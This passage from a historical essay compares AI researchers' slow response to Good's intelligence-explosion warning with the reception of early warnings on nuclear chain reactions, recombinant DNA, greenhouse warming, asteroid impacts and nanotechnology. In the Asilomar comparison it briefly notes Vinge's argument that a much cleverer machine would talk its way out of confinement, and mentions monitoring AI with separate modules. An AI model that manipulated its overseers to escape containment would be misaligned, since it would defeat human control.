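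The view that researchers were waiting for a better argument has the least support. Their median opinion stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, and many of them may never have read the improved versions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The most important improvement also came after attention had risen. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates of the returns to research effort in three areas of AI. A value above 1 means that progress would speed up after full automation. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but they are uncertain because the data are limited and a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold progress back.

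Even this improvement depended on technical progress, because nobody could have estimated how AI research responds to more effort without decades of results. The causes are hardest to separate between 2012 and 2015, when deep learning's successes, the companies' investments, Bostrom's book, the open letter and Musk's donation all came. No large survey tracked ordinary machine-learning researchers' opinions of an intelligence explosion between the AAAI panel and 2016, so nobody can say how many had changed their minds before money and famous people became involved.

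## How other sciences received early warnings

Historians cannot fully separate the effects of technical results, money and prominent supporters by studying AI alone. Other sciences received early warnings under different conditions, including warnings about nuclear chain reactions, recombinant DNA, warming caused by carbon dioxide, large asteroid impacts, and machines that build things atom by atom.

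| Danger | Early warning | Organised response | Years between | What closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | Attempted secrecy pact, 1939 | 6 | The discovery of fission and the approach of war |
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack, 1971 | Moratorium and Asilomar conference, 1974–75 | 3–4 | Experiments that laboratories could already do |
| Greenhouse warming | Arrhenius, 1896 | Charney report, 1979 | 83 | Measurements of carbon dioxide and computer models |
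| Asteroid impact | Alvarez and colleagues, 1980 | NASA's survey goal, 1998 | 18 | A crater, a comet that hit Jupiter, and better cameras |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Drexler, 1986 | Reports by scientific academies, 2004–06 | 18 | Nothing; interest faded |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | AAAI panel, 2008–09 | 43 | Popular interest, followed by technical progress |

These intervals depend on what counts as a response. If the 1972 Serbelloni meeting counts, AI researchers responded after only seven years. Counting a 1981 NASA workshop shortens the interval for asteroids to one year. Neither meeting had much immediate effect.

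### A chain reaction without an element

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a nucleus hit by one neutron gave off two, those two could hit two more nuclei, and the number of nuclei hit would double at every step. After 80 doublings, a single step would involve about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. According to Bernstein's *Leo Szilard* (1987), fission was discovered five years after Szilard had this idea, and the atomic bomb was built 12 years after it.

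Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way. Like Good in 1965, he had thought of a process that would feed itself but had nothing to run it on. He still took precautions, which the historian Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and warned of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Szilard's complaint also applies to McCarthy's wish in 1972 to leave policy until researchers knew more.

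Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected he wanted to profit from the patent. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says these physicists were neither foolish nor unimaginative. Szilard's patent relied partly on particles that nobody had observed, such as pairs of neutrons bound together. In one reaction he considered, beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two, but this consumes energy. Szilard's idea fits Stent's definition of a premature discovery better than Good's idea does, because physicists knew of no reaction that could supply the missing step.

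The discovery of fission supplied it at the end of 1938. When Szilard heard the news in January, he knew to measure how many neutrons each fission released. A chain reaction grows only if those neutrons cause, on average, more than one further fission. By mid-March Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Good's intelligence explosion also depends on a threshold, in the returns to research effort, but AI researchers had no comparable measurement before 2009.

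The physicists still disagreed about what to do. Fermi answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. The AAAI panel's advice to reassure the public was conservative in Fermi's sense.

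Fermi agreed to delay publication if the majority wanted to, and physicists in Britain and Washington promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Weart explains that the French thought a bomb was many years away and feared losing credit and money if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or another leading physicist might have convinced them. The Paris team published in April 1939, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

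The physicists tried again in June 1940, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks American physicists were censoring themselves without a government order. They had already withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to a much scarcer material. In a case study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that the delay may have mattered little because the project was far behind for other reasons.

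Szilard's early work took little effort, and most of the details in his patent were wrong, but it gave him a framework for understanding fission by the time others discovered it. A small group studying Good's argument in the 1970s could have hoped for a similar benefit.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists responded much faster, although the danger they feared never appeared. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which is common in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, told Berg that the experiment might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and had to stop (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended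 the work that winter.

Other biologists were worried too. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily that year stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. Mertz later found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. At a meeting in 1972, somebody asked whether she had put the combined DNA into bacteria, and she said she had sterilised it instead.

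These researchers were themselves at risk. Berg had his staff tested, and all of them had antibodies from exposure to SV40, though none was ill. He had also visited a building at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) dedicated to scientists who had caught fatal diseases from their research. But at a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save.

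By that summer, two other laboratories had copied combined DNA in bacteria, and participants at a June conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and reports that everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict guidelines.

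The NIH published guidelines in July 1976 that combined physical and biological containment. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. Biological precautions included using weakened bacteria, of which only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withdraw money from anyone who broke the rules.

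The biologists agreed on precautions without evidence that the danger was real. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, admit that there were few data for a scientifically defensible judgement in 1975. Twenty years and millions of experiments later, they knew of no documented harm to public health, and most such experiments were no longer regulated. They think the rules worked well because officials could relax them as knowledge grew. Since the biologists had acted without proof of danger, AI researchers could not reasonably have demanded it before discussing precautions of their own.

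Berg and Singer also explain that the organisers deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the agenda in 1975 because time was short and they thought it "premature to consider applications that were so speculative". The scientists best known for acting early therefore treated distant applications much as McCarthy had treated superhuman machines. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and would have helped participants understand that threat.

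Mertz lost the most by being cautious. She gave up experiments that might have made her the first person to clone a gene, and more senior scientists later secured the patents. Stanford filed for one in November 1974, three months before the conference. Researchers at another Californian university broke the new rules in the race to clone insulin.

### Why the AAAI chairs rejected the comparison

Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel, chose Asilomar partly for its symbolism and wanted their report to be as crisp and easy to digest as the biologists' report. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had needed to deal urgently with fast-moving work during a moratorium, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

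About five years later, Selman gave two more specific differences. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment and a ban on some experiments had dealt with much of that risk. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, for example, but would find it much harder to restrict underlying technologies such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems or monitoring them with separate AI modules.

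Selman's first difference is a good reason why AI had no moratorium before 2009. Mertz had planned a particular experiment that Pollack could ask her to stop. Nobody could name an AI experiment likely to start an intelligence explosion, and Lenat's EURISKO, which rewrote its own rules, was far too weak to harm anyone. But the lack of such an experiment is a weaker reason for not researching precautions, which people can study before there is anything to ban.

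The second difference, which is less clear, is that biologists in 1975 could use laboratory techniques that already worked on dangerous germs, while AI researchers had no equivalent. Vinge argued that a machine much cleverer than its guards would talk its way out of confinement. But nobody in the field had developed containment methods and found them useless, so the lack of a method was partly due to neglect.

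ARPA was AI's dominant funder for much of the period and could have attached safety conditions to its grants, as the NIH did. But protecting public health was part of the NIH's purpose, while ARPA was a military research agency whose job was to develop useful technology.

### Carbon dioxide and the long wait

The history of greenhouse warming shows that a prediction backed by equations may still get little attention. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. This was barely a warning, because he expected the change to take many centuries and thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. I. J. Good also wanted the event he predicted to happen.

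Most scientists dismissed the idea that human emissions could change the climate. The American Institute of Physics's history describes it as one of many speculations about climate, and not the most plausible. The few people who examined it used clumsy experiments and rough approximations to argue that emissions could not matter. Others thought a "balance of nature" governed the climate and people were too puny to upset it. Specialists' published rebuttals can therefore be wrong, and AI researchers seldom published any rebuttals to Good.

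In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer and amateur meteorologist, argued that greenhouse warming had begun. He calculated that a rise of about 10% in carbon dioxide explained a rise of 0.25°C in temperature, and that a doubling would add 2°C. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) reports that most scientists found his arguments implausible. Weart, in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), concludes that scientists learned almost nothing of value about the subject for more than half a century after 1896. He attributes its revival in the 1950s to "an accidental confluence of old interests and new techniques".

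From 1958 Charles Keeling measured carbon dioxide accurately enough to show that it was rising every year, and computers let researchers model the atmosphere in more detail. Scientific advisers to the US president discussed the problem in 1965, the year of Good's paper. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. Arrhenius's basic claim still held, and the panel could now check it against measurements and several models.

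Solomonoff's 1985 equations lacked this kind of support. Arrhenius's experience suggests that Good would not have gained many more followers by adding equations to his paper.

### An asteroid and a search that could finish

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two nuclear chemists reported high levels of iridium in clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. The team calculated that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide could have delivered it.

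Many geologists found this hard to accept. *Climate change prediction* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, quotes the geologist Anthony Hallam, who thought researchers should explore changes on Earth thoroughly before invoking "strange happenings in outer space". The palaeontologist Dale Russell said his colleagues favoured explanations that met a "principle of minimum astonishment". Geologists had spent more than a century explaining the past through slow, familiar processes, and they associated sudden catastrophes with religious accounts of floods and miracles. Good's argument was similarly associated with science fiction, but the Alvarez team, unlike Good, had a measurement that others could repeat.

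By 1991 researchers had identified a crater of the right age in Mexico. In 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter, which showed that large impacts still happen. Better electronic cameras also made searching the sky cheaper. In 1998 NASA adopted a ten-year goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and astronomers reached it a few years late.

Specialists could also estimate the risk of an impact. If one able to kill a billion people happens once every 500,000 years, it causes an average of 2,000 deaths a year, more than airline crashes cause in a typical year, although in almost every year impacts kill no one. Astronomers can calculate an object's orbit to learn whether it is on course to hit the Earth, so officials can see what a search achieves with each object it checks. A search for dangerous self-improving programs in 1998 would have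 had nothing similar to count.

Research on asteroid impacts went ahead despite its association with science fiction. NASA's 1992 plan for an asteroid survey took the name Spaceguard from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Astronomers could borrow the name without losing credibility because they could also photograph asteroids. This weakens the idea that the science fiction label alone kept the intelligence explosion out of AI journals.

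### A warning that faded

Molecular nanotechnology is the closest parallel to Good's idea, since both involve machines making more machines in a process that feeds itself. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described machines that would put atoms in chosen places and could build copies of themselves. If they copied themselves without limit, they might consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

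Drexler's warning about self-replicating nanomachines reached a wider public in 2000 through a magazine article by Bill Joy, who also worried about intelligent robots. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, answered that such nanomachines were impossible because their manipulators would be too big and too sticky to place atoms one by one. Drexler replied that he had never proposed the design Smalley attacked. Meanwhile, the US government was spending heavily on "nanotechnology", but most of the money went to new materials, electronics and medicine.

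In 2004 Drexler and a colleague argued that atom-by-atom manufacturing would not need free-living, self-replicating machines, so accidental runaway replication was easy to avoid. That year two British academies focused on the possible toxicity of nanoparticles, which companies were already making. In 2006 an American academy committee said that nobody could yet reliably predict what Drexler's kind of manufacturing would eventually achieve. Nobody had built the self-replicating machines or proved them impossible, and most of the people who had paid attention to the warning about runaway replication lost interest.

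In 2005 an observer would have struggled to predict whether the intelligence explosion or Drexler's machines would attract renewed interest. Both ideas involved a runaway process with no working example, and both had a small following outside the main research laboratories. The intelligence explosion had more support from its field's founders, but Drexler had published more detailed designs. The two ideas later fared differently mainly because researchers built capable AI systems but not Drexler's machines.

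### The cases on the same features

The next table compares conditions at the time of each organised response, with the whole period before 2009 for AI.

| Case | Demonstrated mechanism | Measurable quantity | Special danger to researchers | Practical containment | Responsible body | Who gave the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | Fission, but no chain reaction yet | Neutrons per fission | Mainly from the Nazis | Withholding results | A weak US committee from late 1939 | An insider without a post |
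| Recombinant DNA | Combined DNA, but no harm | Survival of bacteria | Yes | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | NIH | Insiders |
| Greenhouse warming | Yes | Carbon dioxide and temperature | No | Lower emissions, at high cost | Several for research, none for emissions | Insiders by 1979 |
| Asteroid impact | Yes | Number and orbits of asteroids | No | Finding and perhaps deflecting them | NASA | Astronomers and physicists |
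| Nanotechnology | No | None agreed | No | Avoiding machines that copy themselves | Agencies with other priorities | Mostly outsiders |
| Intelligence explosion | Only in weak programs | None agreed | No | None tested | None | Some insiders, later mostly outsiders |

Recombinant DNA has an entry in every column and had the quickest response. Before 2009, the intelligence explosion most resembled nanotechnology. The main difference was that senior insiders supported the idea of an intelligence explosion, but their support was not enough to produce research. Szilard was also an insider, and his colleagues ignored him until fission gave them something to measure.

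A warning could get a response without a full demonstration. No bacterium had harmed anyone and no chain reaction had run, but in both cases laboratories could take the next step within months. This supports the view that AI researchers lacked an obvious occasion to act. Geologists and climate scientists were also slow to accept dramatic claims, which counts somewhat against explanations specific to AI, such as its damaged reputation.

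### Do scientists understate alarming claims?

Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They compared what happened with forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the main international body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC expected the sea to rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. The IPCC's 2007 forecast of a 0.18 to 0.59 metre rise by 2100 left out any rapid future change in how the polar ice sheets flow, because existing models could not represent it reliably. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

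They trace the pattern to values that usually serve scientists well, such as restraint and scepticism. A dramatic claim provokes emotion, so scientists demand more evidence for it than for a dull one. Researchers also often require 95% confidence before reporting a result, which protects them from false alarms but makes them miss real effects. If missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, precautions make sense once the danger's probability passes 1%.

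Scientists who raise alarms can also suffer for it. In 1992 NASA scientists warned that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The weather was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011.

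In *Climate Catastrophe* (2007), the climate scientist James Hansen says that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on global warming, and that the department specifically criticised parts of the paper. This is Hansen's own account, but it describes a sponsor punishing a warning, which the funding explanation lacks in AI's case. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), Hansen grants that caution has merits but warns that too much of it may "lock in future disasters".

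In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, another climate scientist, doubts that there is a general bias toward reticence. He thinks the examples show a preference for numbers over qualitative judgements, and notes that many scientists make dramatic predictions. When some of them forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, he objected because the forecast had no physical basis, not because it was alarming. He also argues that the theory is hard to refute, since reticent scientists would not admit to being reticent. Even the original study's evidence is mixed, because the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than followed.

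Schmidt's explanation fits AI better in one respect. AI's founders made dramatic forecasts of success for years, so they had no general dislike of drama, and Good gave them no numbers to work with. But the least-drama explanation fits the AAAI panel. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the bias against drama is stronger in groups writing a joint assessment than in individuals. The panel's report left out McAllester's much less sceptical view, as the IPCC had left the most uncertain and alarming part of its subject out of its main figures.

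### The limits of five cases

Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially because several conditions usually occurred together. In the fission case, for example, there was a measurable quantity and war was approaching. The cases also differ in what people needed to do. Astronomers could search for asteroids without giving up their own research, whereas Mertz had to abandon an experiment and Joliot would have had to risk losing credit for a discovery.

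Hindsight affects the choice of cases even more. People remember Szilard and Arrhenius because later discoveries supported them. Wellerstein suggests that a visionary may simply be "a crank who later turns out to be correct". Including recombinant DNA and nanotechnology reduces this bias only a little, because both are famous. Most ignored warnings that never came true have probably left few traces, so a collection of well-known cases makes specialists' neglect look more foolish than it usually is.

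A fairer comparison would start with all the warnings scientists published around 1965 and follow each one, whether or not it proved right. Good's would be on that list, probably among many now forgotten, and a researcher reading them at the time would have had to choose which ones deserved a few weeks of work.
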